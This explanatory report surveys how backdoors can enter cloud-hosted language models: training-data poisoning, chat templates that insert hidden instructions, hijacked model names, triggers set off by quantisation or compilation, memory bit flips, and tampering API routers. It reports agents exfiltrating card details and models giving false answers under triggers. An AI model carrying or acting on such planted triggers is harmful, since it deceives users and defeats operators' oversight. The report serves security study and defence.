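# Backdoor attacks on cloud-hosted large language models: feasibility and the limits of the evidence

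## What is a backdoor in a language model, and what does cloud hosting change?

A backdoor in a large language model is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted to appear only under a chosen condition. This condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a date, a file path or even the length of the input. The resulting behaviour, called the payload, can be a harmful answer, insecure code or a command, for example. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. Researchers often call backdoors "trojans".

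Many people and companies use language models that run on a provider's servers. They send text through an interface and get text back, without having a copy of the model. A hosted model can carry a backdoor like any other, but a customer can examine much less of it than someone who has the model's files.

Those files contain weights, which are large tables of numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and code that runs the calculation, as Microsoft explained in a February 2026 post on its security blog. A saved file of weights is called a checkpoint. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes how the model generates text by repeatedly computing the most likely next token and adding it to the sequence. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over enormous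 amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, and adjusts the weights so that they predict that text better. Post-training uses smaller and more carefully chosen data, such as model answers and human comparisons of good and bad replies, to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on new examples. Each of these steps changes the weights, so each is an opportunity to plant a backdoor. The usual method is data poisoning, which means inserting chosen examples into the training data. The resulting rule, "if trigger, then payload", is stored in the same weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, not in any line of code.

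A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in the input, so an attacker normally needs influence during both training and use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, reports that in the literature on predictive systems such as image classifiers, only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the later inputs. With language models, the attacker may not need to control the inputs. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detection, distinguishes backdoors that the attacker triggers from those that ordinary users trigger unknowingly. In the second kind, the trigger is a common word, and the model responds with propaganda or misinformation aimed at whoever types it.

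The idea of a backdoor comes from image recognition and an early form of cloud service. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who sends a network's design and training images to a cloud company and gets trained weights back. Acting as a dishonest company, the researchers copied some of the training images of handwritten digits, added a small bright mark in one corner and gave the copies false labels. The resulting network almost always misread marked digits, while its error rate on unmarked digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honest network. In a second experiment, a network classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. The backdoor still had some effect after the researchers retrained the network's last layers on Swedish signs, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the sticker. IARPA,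 the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on trojans that started with image classifiers in 2020 and reached large language models in 2024, after Meta had released the weights of its LLaMA models. By then, backdoors could produce whole passages of text or code instead of just a wrong label. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) list 19,264 models built for its test rounds. Only 194 of them were large language models, and none had more than 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

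### The attacker's two aims

An attacker wants two probabilities to come apart:

- P(payload | trigger) should be high.
- P(payload | no trigger) should be low.

The vertical bar means "given". Researchers estimate the first probability with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. They estimate the second with the leakage rate, the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload appears.

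Suppose a tester who knows the trigger puts it into 100 inputs and gets the payload 98 times, then runs 10,000 ordinary inputs and never gets it. The ASR is 98% and the measured leakage rate is zero, but both are estimates. At the usual 95% confidence, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 93% to above 99%, and the true leakage rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. On a service that answers a million requests a day, that leakage rate would produce 300 stray payloads daily, probably enough for somebody to notice. Neither figure measures how often the trigger appears in requests. If one request in 100,000 contains it, the same service produces about ten intended payloads a day.

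Besides low leakage, the attacker needs the model to keep performing its intended task well. In Gu and colleagues' formulation, the user tests the returned network on held-out images and rejects it if accuracy falls below a threshold, a*. The attacker has to meet that threshold without having seen the images. A language model that never leaked its payload but had become noticeably worse at arithmetic would fail this kind of check.

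Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), who built a benchmark of such attacks named BackdoorLLM, express the training objective as a sum to be made as small as possible:

clean loss + λ × backdoor loss

A loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. The clean loss covers ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, the backdoor loss covers triggered prompts with the payload as the "right" answer, and λ sets how much the backdoor loss counts relative to the clean loss. One set of weights has to satisfy both terms, and it often can. Li and colleagues fine-tuned several open models, and in one test the payload was a refusal to answer harmless questions. On 200 test prompts, Llama-2-13b-Chat refused 91.5% of the time with a trigger word in the prompt and 0.5% without it. Other combinations did badly. When they tried to slant the tone of the same model's answers with a trigger of the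 "2024" type, the payload appeared on only 13.2% of triggered prompts. They suspect that a number was not distinctive enough.

An ASR must also be compared with the unmodified model's rate for the same behavior. In another test, the payload was compliance with a harmful request. The backdoored Mistral-7b-Instruct complied with 89.8% of triggered requests, but the original model already complied with about 84%. On Llama-2-13b-Chat, the same method raised compliance from 9.1% without the trigger to 90.9% with it, an increase clearly caused by the backdoor. Li and colleagues trained all these models themselves, so their results show what a backdoor does once it is in place, but not whether an outsider could get one into a commercial service.

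### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and infected files

Jailbreaks and prompt injections can look like backdoors from outside. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to withhold, exploiting a weakness that nobody planted. In a prompt injection, someone slips instructions into the text that the model processes, and these override the application developer's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instructions in a web page or document that an application later fetches for an innocent user.

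Jailbreaks and prompt injections happen while the model is in use and do not change its weights. Xu and Parhi classify them as inference-phase attacks and backdoors as training-phase attacks. The difference matters to anyone looking for evidence, because an injected instruction has to state somewhere what the attacker wants, while a backdoor trigger can be a harmless-looking word that contains no instruction. The trigger works only on a model whose training tied that word to the payload.

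The categories overlap. A backdoor's payload can itself be a jailbreak, as when poisoned training data makes a model comply with any forbidden request that includes a certain phrase. An attacker can also deliver a trigger through a fetched document, as in a prompt injection. Some researchers extend the word "backdoor" to conditional rules hidden in a prompt, and Xu and Parhi include attacks in which the builder of a customised assistant writes such a rule into its standing instructions. The operator can remove that kind of rule by deleting the text, but a backdoor in the weights would remain.

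Model files and the data shipped with them can also contain malicious code, which can run as soon as somebody loads the file, whatever prompts the model later receives. Malware scanners are the first defence, and Microsoft offers this scanning for high-visibility models on Foundry, its platform for AI models. A learned backdoor contains no malicious code for these scanners to find. It does harm through the model's output, when a person believes that output or a program executes it.

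People have found files with malicious code in public model repositories, but Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". They had run the programme's detectors on models from repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This result is weak reassurance for language models, because they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for the largest ones.

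A tester may not be able to tell from behaviour alone whether a failure is a backdoor, because a backdoor is defined by intent, which a model's outputs don't reveal. Reese and colleagues had constant trouble with false alarms in image classifiers, because a clean network also has inputs that make it fail. Some are adversarial examples, which an attacker finds by searching a finished network for weak spots. Others trigger what the programme called natural trojans, shortcuts that the model learned from its data by accident, such as associating cows with grass.

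### Four ways to host a model

In the 2017 scenario, the cloud company returned the weights, so the user could at least inspect them. Many customers of today's services never receive the weights. How much this matters depends on the arrangement between the publisher who made or uploaded the model, the operator who runs it, and the customer.

In the simplest arrangement, one developer makes the model, runs it and sells access through a closed API (an interface through which programs send text and receive answers). In a cloud catalogue, the operator offers models from other publishers. A customer can also obtain a checkpoint, upload it to rented servers and run it there. Another option is to send training examples to a fine-tuning API. The provider then trains its own model further on those examples and hosts the result without handing over the weights. The table shows how these roles are usually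 divided, though a particular contract may divide them differently.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can change them | What the customer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own closed API | The developer | The developer | Output text, and output probabilities if the API returns them |
| Third party's model in a cloud catalogue | The operator runs a copy; the publisher keeps the original | The publisher, before delivery and with each new version; the operator, in the copy it runs | Output, as above; also the public checkpoint, if the publisher released one |
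| Checkpoint that the customer uploads to rented servers | The customer, on the operator's machines | The publisher, before the download; the customer and whoever controls the machines, afterwards | Weights, internal activations and accompanying code; seldom the training data |
| Customer's fine-tune of a provider's model | The provider | The provider directly; the customer through the uploaded examples | The uploaded examples and the output |

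The table omits intruders, who could act in any row, for instance by taking over a publisher's name in a catalogue. Reese and colleagues point out that hosting services keep many clients' models on shared infrastructure, where a small misconfiguration might let an outsider alter a model's parameters. They add that a company's own servers face many of the same threats.

Customers who fine-tune a cloud-hosted model can change its weights but cannot read them, although the two abilities usually go together. Because these customers can change the weights, Vassilev and colleagues put public fine-tuning APIs in the same class of attacker capability, "model control", as openly available weights. A dishonest customer could plant a backdoor deliberately, and an honest one could do so unknowingly by fine-tuning on a contaminated dataset.

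Hosting also changes who is exposed to some risks and what a customer can test. Malware in a model file threatens the operator's machines first, because the operator loads the file. The operator may also filter the model's inputs and outputs, in which case a customer's test measures the whole system and cannot isolate the weights. Unless the operator commits to a fixed version, the weights may change after the customer has tested them.

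### Three levels of access

Security researchers classify a tester's access to a model as white-box, grey-box or black-box. With white-box access, the tester has the weights and can record the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. With grey-box access to a hosted language model, the tester gets the output text and the probabilities the model assigned to candidate tokens. Black-box access gives only the output text, so the same hosted model can be grey-box or black-box depending on whether its API returns probabilities. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines grey-box access more broadly, to include any partial view of the model's internals.

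Each level of access allows different tests. According to Casper and colleagues, queries alone are enough to run test sets and try hand-written attacks. With output probabilities, the tester can also guide a search by altering an input step by step and checking whether a suspect answer becomes more likely. Other searches use gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in the input. These searches, studies of the model's internal mechanisms and unrestricted fine-tuning all require white-box access or what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, where the tester can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights.

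Even an auditor with white-box access, who sees the weights, training procedure and source code, typically doesn't see the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing. This gap matters for data poisoning. In NIST's taxonomy, however, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, so "white-box" can mean access to quite different amounts of evidence.

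Of the four arrangements, only the uploaded checkpoint gives the customer white-box access to the model that answers its queries. In a February 2026 post, Microsoft announced a scanner that searches a language model for likely triggers. The scanner needs the model files, so it does not work through an API. A customer with an uploaded checkpoint could run it. A catalogue customer could run it on the public checkpoint, where one exists, but would have to trust that the operator serves the same file. With a closed API or a hosted fine-tune, only the provider can run it.

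## Where between publisher and customer can a backdoor get in?

Many parties handle a hosted model between its training data and a customer's request. Website authors and data suppliers provide the text, and the publisher trains the weights on it and releases a checkpoint. Volunteers often compress that checkpoint and repackage it with a chat template, the small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. A repository such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, stores the package under a name, and a cloud catalogue fetches it by that name. The operator may compress the weights again, convert the model to suit its hardware, and load it into the memory of machines that several clients share. An application developer may add standing instructions, and a reseller may forward the customer's request to the operator and return the answer. Any of these parties, or an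 intruder who takes the place of one, could tamper with what the customer receives. Poisoning the training data or editing the weights as an insider requires some influence over how the model is made, but people who had no part in making it can also use the later entry points.

### Abandoned names in a model catalogue

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of its owner's account name and the model's title. Software that asks for "Author/ModelName" gets whatever files are currently at that address. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that a stranger could take over such an address after the owner deleted their account. Hugging Face made the account name available again, so anyone could register it, create a model with the old title and receive the requests meant for the original.

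If the author has deleted the account, users may notice, because requests fail until someone registers the name again. A transfer of ownership is harder to spot. When one organisation transfers its models to another, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing software keeps working. If the old organisation then deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, requests for the old name go to the attacker's files instead of being redirected, with no interruption for users.

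Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two commercial clouds. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue called Model Garden, which showed a green check mark beside each model that Google had verified as deployable. Several of these models came from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded their own model under the old model's name and deployed it through Vertex AI. Their model contained code that opened a reverse shell, a connection back to their servers that let them run commands on the machine. This gave them access to the container that hosted the model, an isolated environment with limited scope. The same steps worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the endpoint's permissions and a first point of entry into the user's Azure environment.

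Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and marks them as unverified, which blocks their deployment. The researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but neither they nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* describes a comparable change at either company. In September 2025 the researchers wrote that the risk still existed for anyone who fetches models by name alone. They had also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names.

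Saraf and Balassiano's demonstration gained code execution on the endpoint. They call their malicious code a "backdoor" in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. They did not train a model to respond to a trigger, so they had no attack success rate or leakage rate to report.

A catalogue that fetches an impostor's file containing a reverse shell would presumably fetch backdoored weights too. A malware scanner would not detect the backdoor, and the weights would open no unusual connections from the endpoint, but they would take more work to produce. A reverse shell succeeds as soon as the model loads, even if the model is useless, whereas a backdoored substitute has to perform about as well as the original. An attacker who had kept a copy of the original could fine-tune it to add the backdoor. All of this is inference from how the catalogues fetched files. The attack also works only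 for names that their owners have abandoned, and it fails if the deployer pins an exact version of the files.

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), a later Unit 42 study, examined the Python software kit that customers use to upload their own checkpoints to Vertex AI. If the customer did not choose a temporary storage area, two versions of the kit generated a predictable name for one and checked whether it existed, but not who owned it. An attacker who knew the customer's project ID could create the storage area first, and the kit would then upload the customer's model to it. Hadad's automated function replaced the uploaded file after about 1.4 seconds, before Google's service collected it at about 2.5 seconds. The substitute ran code when the serving container loaded it.

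This attack needed no access to the customer's account, but it worked only if the default storage area did not yet exist in that region. Google added a random element to the storage area's name on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April. According to The Hacker News (2026), Unit 42 saw no real-world exploitation.

Hadad's test comes close to the substitution that a backdoor attacker would need, but the file Hadad replaced was only 601 bytes. A language model's checkpoint usually takes up gigabytes, and the attacker would need a backdoored version ready before the upload began. An attacker could conceivably prepare one for a well-known public checkpoint, but for a private fine-tune would first have to steal the weights. Credentials taken from the container did give Hadad access to files from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including a complete model with trained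 weights, but Hadad reported only reading those files, not changing them.

### A conditional instruction in the chat template

An attacker can also change the chat template without altering the weights. A chat model takes its input in a fixed format, with markers that show who is speaking, and the template puts the input into that format at every call. Many templates are programs in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. In GGUF, a popular file format for compressed models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. Publishers typically release uncompressed weights, and community members make most of the GGUF files that people run.

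Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed what a malicious repackager could do with this arrangement. They added fewer than ten lines to a template. At every call, those lines check whether the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase. If it does, the template inserts the attacker's instruction ahead of the operator's own system prompt, the standing instructions that models learn to treat as authoritative. In symbols, let m be the conversation, T the original template, T′ the altered one, τ the trigger phrase and π the attacker's instruction:

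- T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains τ
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

When the phrase is absent, the model reads exactly the text it would have read with the clean template, so the two versions behave alike and tests that omit the phrase cannot distinguish them. A backdoor in the weights only approximates this, because training has to balance the payload against ordinary behaviour. However, a template backdoor relies on the model obeying an instruction that it reads for the first time in that call, because the model has not learned the payload in training.

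Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and most followed the hidden instructions. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, with and without the phrase, on 500 inputs per combination. In one attack, the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no phrase, and 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase. The phrase alone, or the altered template alone, shifted accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. For example, a model replied that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

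Another attack made the models include a link the attacker chose. The link appeared in 90% of triggered answers when it was visible, 81% when the model had to hide it in a page comment and 67% when the model had to encode it. No model produced the link in the other conditions. Three of the models gave similar results on four inference engines, the programs that load a model file and run it.

A backdoor in an agent, a model that acts through software tools, can cause harmful actions as well as bad text. Fogel and colleagues ran Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, with an altered file and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was the appearance of the card fields at checkout, so nobody had to type a special phrase. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the shopper's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally.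 It sent nothing in three runs that never reached checkout, but these samples are very small. On AgentDojo, a larger benchmark, the attack's success rates were 60.9% for Mistral-8B, 68.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% for Qwen3-8B, against at most 0.8% without the trigger. Qwen3-8B often reached its text limit while reasoning, or reasoned only about the user's task.

Fogel and colleagues claim that the attack bypasses every prompt-injection defence they tried, but on a second benchmark one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%. That defence also made the agent fail all its legitimate tasks, so no operator would want it. The defences they tried look for hostile content in users' messages or fetched documents, but the template inserts its instruction above both.

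The researchers uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, whose automated scanners did not flag them, and later removed the files. When the researchers published, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, had committed to a fix. Anyone who has the file can read the template as plain text and compare it with the publisher's version, but a simple comparison would also flag the legitimate changes that many companies make to their templates.

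*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a simpler design in which the altered template adds the same backdoor instruction to every system prompt, so the model has to detect the trigger. In Fogel and colleagues' version, the template checks for the trigger and adds the instruction only when the trigger is present.

Apart from the upload test, Fogel and colleagues ran their experiments on files that they served themselves, not on a commercial cloud service. The attacker only needs to publish a file that somebody else will deploy. A customer who uploaded such a file to rented servers would upload the altered template with it, and a catalogue operator who used the bundled template without checking it would be exposed in the same way. The developer of a closed API uses its own template, so an outside repackager could not insert a backdoor this way. Customers who use a model through an API see neither the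 template nor the text it produces, so they could not tell a template backdoor from one in the weights.

### Standing instructions in customised assistants

An older attack of this kind needed no model file. OpenAI let users build "GPTs", customised versions of ChatGPT, by writing instructions in ordinary language, and it opened a store for sharing them. By early 2024, OpenAI had counted more than 3 million GPTs. People using a GPT could not read its builder's instructions.

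Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, studied how a dishonest builder could hide a backdoor in a customized model's instructions. They wrote instructions for sorting texts into categories and added a rule that sent any text with a trigger to a category of the attacker's choice. The trigger could be a particular word, a sentence structure (such as opening with a subordinate clause) or a topic. With a topic trigger, the attacker does not have to alter the input. If the topic is world affairs, for instance, every news item about it activates the rule.

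The experiments used six models that were prominent at the time: LLaMA2, Mistral, Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-3. The five datasets covered film reviews, spam messages, news topics, encyclopaedia entries and product reviews. In the spam dataset, all six models put every message containing the trigger word into the attacker's category. On film reviews, the success rate ranged from 82.3% for Mistral with one target category to 100% for GPT-4. With only two categories, random guessing would reach 50%. The sentence-structure trigger succeeded more than 98% of the time on news topics with GPT-3.5.

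Zhang and colleagues describe accuracy on ordinary inputs as comparable with and without the backdoor. On the spam dataset, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.8% or 94.0%, depending on the target category, and Claude-3's fell further, from 94.3% to 86.8% or 83.5%. A user with a labelled test set might have noticed a drop as large as Claude-3's, though not its cause.

The attacker only had to build the assistant. Zhang and colleagues ran the open models locally and the closed ones through their providers' APIs, so some of the evidence comes from live hosted models. They did not publish a malicious GPT, so they did not test whether OpenAI's review of shared assistants would have stopped one. They showed in 2024 that hosted models would follow a conditional rule in their prompt, which is roughly what instruction-following models are designed to do. The weakness was that users had to trust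 instructions that only the builder and OpenAI could see.

### Compression and compilation

Even an operator who fetches the right files may not run them exactly as published. Many operators quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory. Different models can become identical after rounding. If a program rounds to whole numbers, for example, weights of 2.6 and 3.4 both become 3. An attacker can therefore start from a quantised model that misbehaves and search the full-precision models that round to it for one that behaves well. The attacker publishes the well-behaved model, and the operator's rounding turns it into the one that misbehaves.

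Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that a checkpoint can pass behaviour checks at full precision and misbehave once loaded at lower precision, as *AGENTQ* (2026) recounts. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), from the University of Bologna, reports an experiment with translation models that an attacker had tuned to confuse friend and foe. The researchers measured no such reversals at 16-bit precision, but after quantisation the rate was as high as 85.02%. *ReQOR* (2026), a paper on defence, lists other payloads that researchers have studied: inserting the attacker's content into answers, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones.

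According to *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), these attacks require control of the published weights or of the quantisation tool. The paper proposes a disguised adapter (a small set of add-on weights) as another way in. A publisher or repackager controls the weights, while the tool belongs to the operator or its software supplier. The experiments were done in a laboratory on models that the researchers prepared themselves. However, the method does not depend on where the model runs, so a cloud operator who quantised a hostile checkpoint would get the same result as anyone else.

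Quantising the model during deployment activates this backdoor, without any trigger in the input. The payload can then appear in answers to ordinary requests, where a customer could find it by testing. Auditors who check only the full-precision checkpoint before deployment can miss it. Even with an honest operator, a catalogue customer who carefully scanned the public checkpoint could still be using a compromised model, unless the scan covered the precision the operator serves.

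Compilation can activate a backdoor that depends on the input. A compiler turns a model into instructions for a particular kind of processor, and it reorders calculations to make them faster. Computers round after each step, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) began by measuring these differences with three widely used compilers. The differences never exceeded about one millionth, and they changed no classifications on 100 sampled inputs per model. The researchers then built models that amplify the differences. They split a network at an internal layer and made a tiny discrepancy in the first half produce a large change in what reaches the second half.

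Before compilation, the trigger had no effect on these models, and four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong. Once the models were compiled, the trigger worked every time, while predictions on clean inputs stayed the same. This held for six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. The attacker had to supply the model but did not have to alter the compiler, which was the official version. Chen and colleagues worked mainly with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. They report that the method extends to language-processing models, but that does not establish that it would work on a large model that writes free text on a commercial service.

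They also examined the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that compilation alone changed how 31 of them classified some inputs. These accidental cases, which they call "natural triggers", arise where a model is almost undecided between two answers. Such cases make it harder to treat a difference between a checkpoint and its compiled version as evidence of an attack.

### Bit flips in memory

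An attacker might also change the weights while the model is running. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that it disturbs the neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. If those bits belong to a weight, the model changes. According to *BitHydra* (2025), a file check would miss this because the attacker corrupts the copy in memory and the file on disk remains intact. When the serving program loads the model again, it can receive the corrupted copy. Common error-correction schemes do not always prevent the flips.

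Peer-reviewed work supports parts of this attack. *Invisible Hands* (2025) cites two papers from the USENIX Security conference. The first, from 2016, covers Rowhammer between virtual machines in a cloud. The second, GPUHammer (2025), covers Rowhammer on the memory of graphics processors, the chips that run most language models. According to *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), researchers have flipped bits of a model's weights in the memory of NVIDIA graphics processors and caused false alarms in traffic monitoring. At the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Cai and colleagues presented DeepVenom, which uses temporary memory faults to plant lasting backdoors in neural networks.

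For language models, *PrisonBreak* (2024) reports that at most 25 well-chosen bit flips can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. That change has no trigger and affects every user, so it is closer to sabotage than to a backdoor. A backdoor requires more precision, which the hardware makes difficult to achieve. *ROBBIN* (Roy and Wang, 2026) points out that each memory chip has its own pattern of bits that can flip. Attacks that ignore this pattern also flip unintended bits, which lowers both the attack success rate and the accuracy on normal inputs. The *ROBBIN* method maps the bits that can flip on the target chip, then chooses where in memory to place the model's weights.

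The attacker generally has to run a program on the same physical machine as the model, know how the weights are laid out and, for Roy and Wang's method, influence where the weights are placed in memory. Sharing a cloud machine with the victim might meet the first requirement, but meeting all of them against a large commercial service is much harder. In 2025, *BitHydra* described the feasibility of bit-flip attacks on language models as largely unexplored. The evidence comes from laboratories and supports the separate steps more strongly than the whole attack on a hosted language model.

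### Routers between the customer and the model

Researchers have found tampering outside the model, on services that people actually use. Many customers reach a hosted model through an API router, a service that offers several providers' models at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the customer's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider. The router therefore handles every prompt and answer as readable text, and the customer cannot tell whether the text that comes back is the provider's answer or a substitute. With a coding agent, the answer can include tool calls, commands that the customer's software executes.

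A dishonest router can use this position in several ways, which *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) orders by subtlety. The crudest is to replace the provider's answer with a malicious tool call. A router can also leave the answer intact and append a malicious call, or use a language model to rewrite the surrounding explanation to match the malicious action. The most elaborate method blends the altered text with the provider's at each token, which keeps the style close to the original.

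Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 real routers in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 from online shops, including the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Nine, about 2%, injected malicious code into answers. Two used adaptive triggers, which hold back the attack until certain conditions are met. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one used a planted private key to take cryptocurrency.

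A router that tampers only under chosen conditions looks the same to the customer as a backdoored model, although the model and its weights are untouched. Somebody is already using conditional attacks against the customers of hosted models. This does not contradict Reese and colleagues' statement that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild, because that statement was about models. The attacker needed only to run a router and attract users. The 2% figure applies to cheap resellers and free services, and it would be wrong to extend it to the gateways that large companies use or to direct connections to a provider.

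An honest router may also expose its customers if it buys access from someone else or relies on a leaked key. Liu and colleagues tested this with a leaked OpenAI key and a set of weakly secured decoy services. The decoys handled 2 billion billed tokens, and the traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of them, the agent was already in a mode that runs commands without asking the user for approval.

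## Can an outsider plant a backdoor through training data?

Developers pretrain language models on text from the public web, so an attacker who can only publish text might be able to plant a backdoor in a hosted model. This attacker needs no account with the provider, no abandoned model name and no altered file. The developer would collect the poisoned pages, train on them and host the backdoored model.

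For an outsider to plant a backdoor through web pages, a crawler has to collect the pages, and the poisoned text has to survive the developer's filters. The model then has to learn the link between trigger and payload, and that link has to survive post-training. The attacker controls none of these steps directly. Most experiments skip collection and filtering by putting the poisoned text straight into the training data.

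### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, large models are hard to poison, because developers train them on more text and the same share means more poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

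The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, giving 72 models.

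The backdoor was meant to make the model output gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with an excerpt from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a model useless on chosen inputs. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions or refuse requests.

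They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in a text are, and would be 10 if every token had a probability of one in ten. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 with the trigger as a successful attack, because text at that level was noticeably degraded.

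The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor was about as strong in the largest model as in the smallest, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

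A second set of experiments used a different payload, switching from English to German, and a method that required less compute. The researchers took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with 0.1% to 5% poisoned data. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on and hardly at all on their share of the data. When the researchers packed many poisoned samples into the same training step, the model needed more of them, possibly because it has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

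Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. How fast it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. In one test, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set it off right after poisoning, but soon stopped doing so. Poison added early in training may therefore be harder to notice by accident, even though its effect has more time to fade.

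### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach because developers usually select it privately. An attacker would have to, for example, infiltrate a contractor that writes training examples. Souly and colleagues note that few people have studied how practical this is, and they tested only what happens once the poisoned examples are in the dataset.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to the results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

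ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit their data about as well, so this one can't reliably predict the number needed for much larger datasets.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading poisoned examples to OpenAI's public fine-tuning API. For the German payload, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. For harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. These were live tests on a hosted model, but the researchers were the customer and supplied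 the poisoned examples themselves, so they did not show that an outsider could get such examples into the training data.

Adding clean examples is an unreliable defence. Removing the Llama backdoor took about 100,000 clean examples that came after the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments with Qwen3-8B in which diluting the poison with clean data could strengthen its effect. In one experiment, this happened only when the poison contained a trigger name.

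Training aimed at the payload worked much better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero on Pythia and below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 100 examples. A developer who does not know the payload could not target it so precisely, although ordinary safety training does directly counter a payload that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

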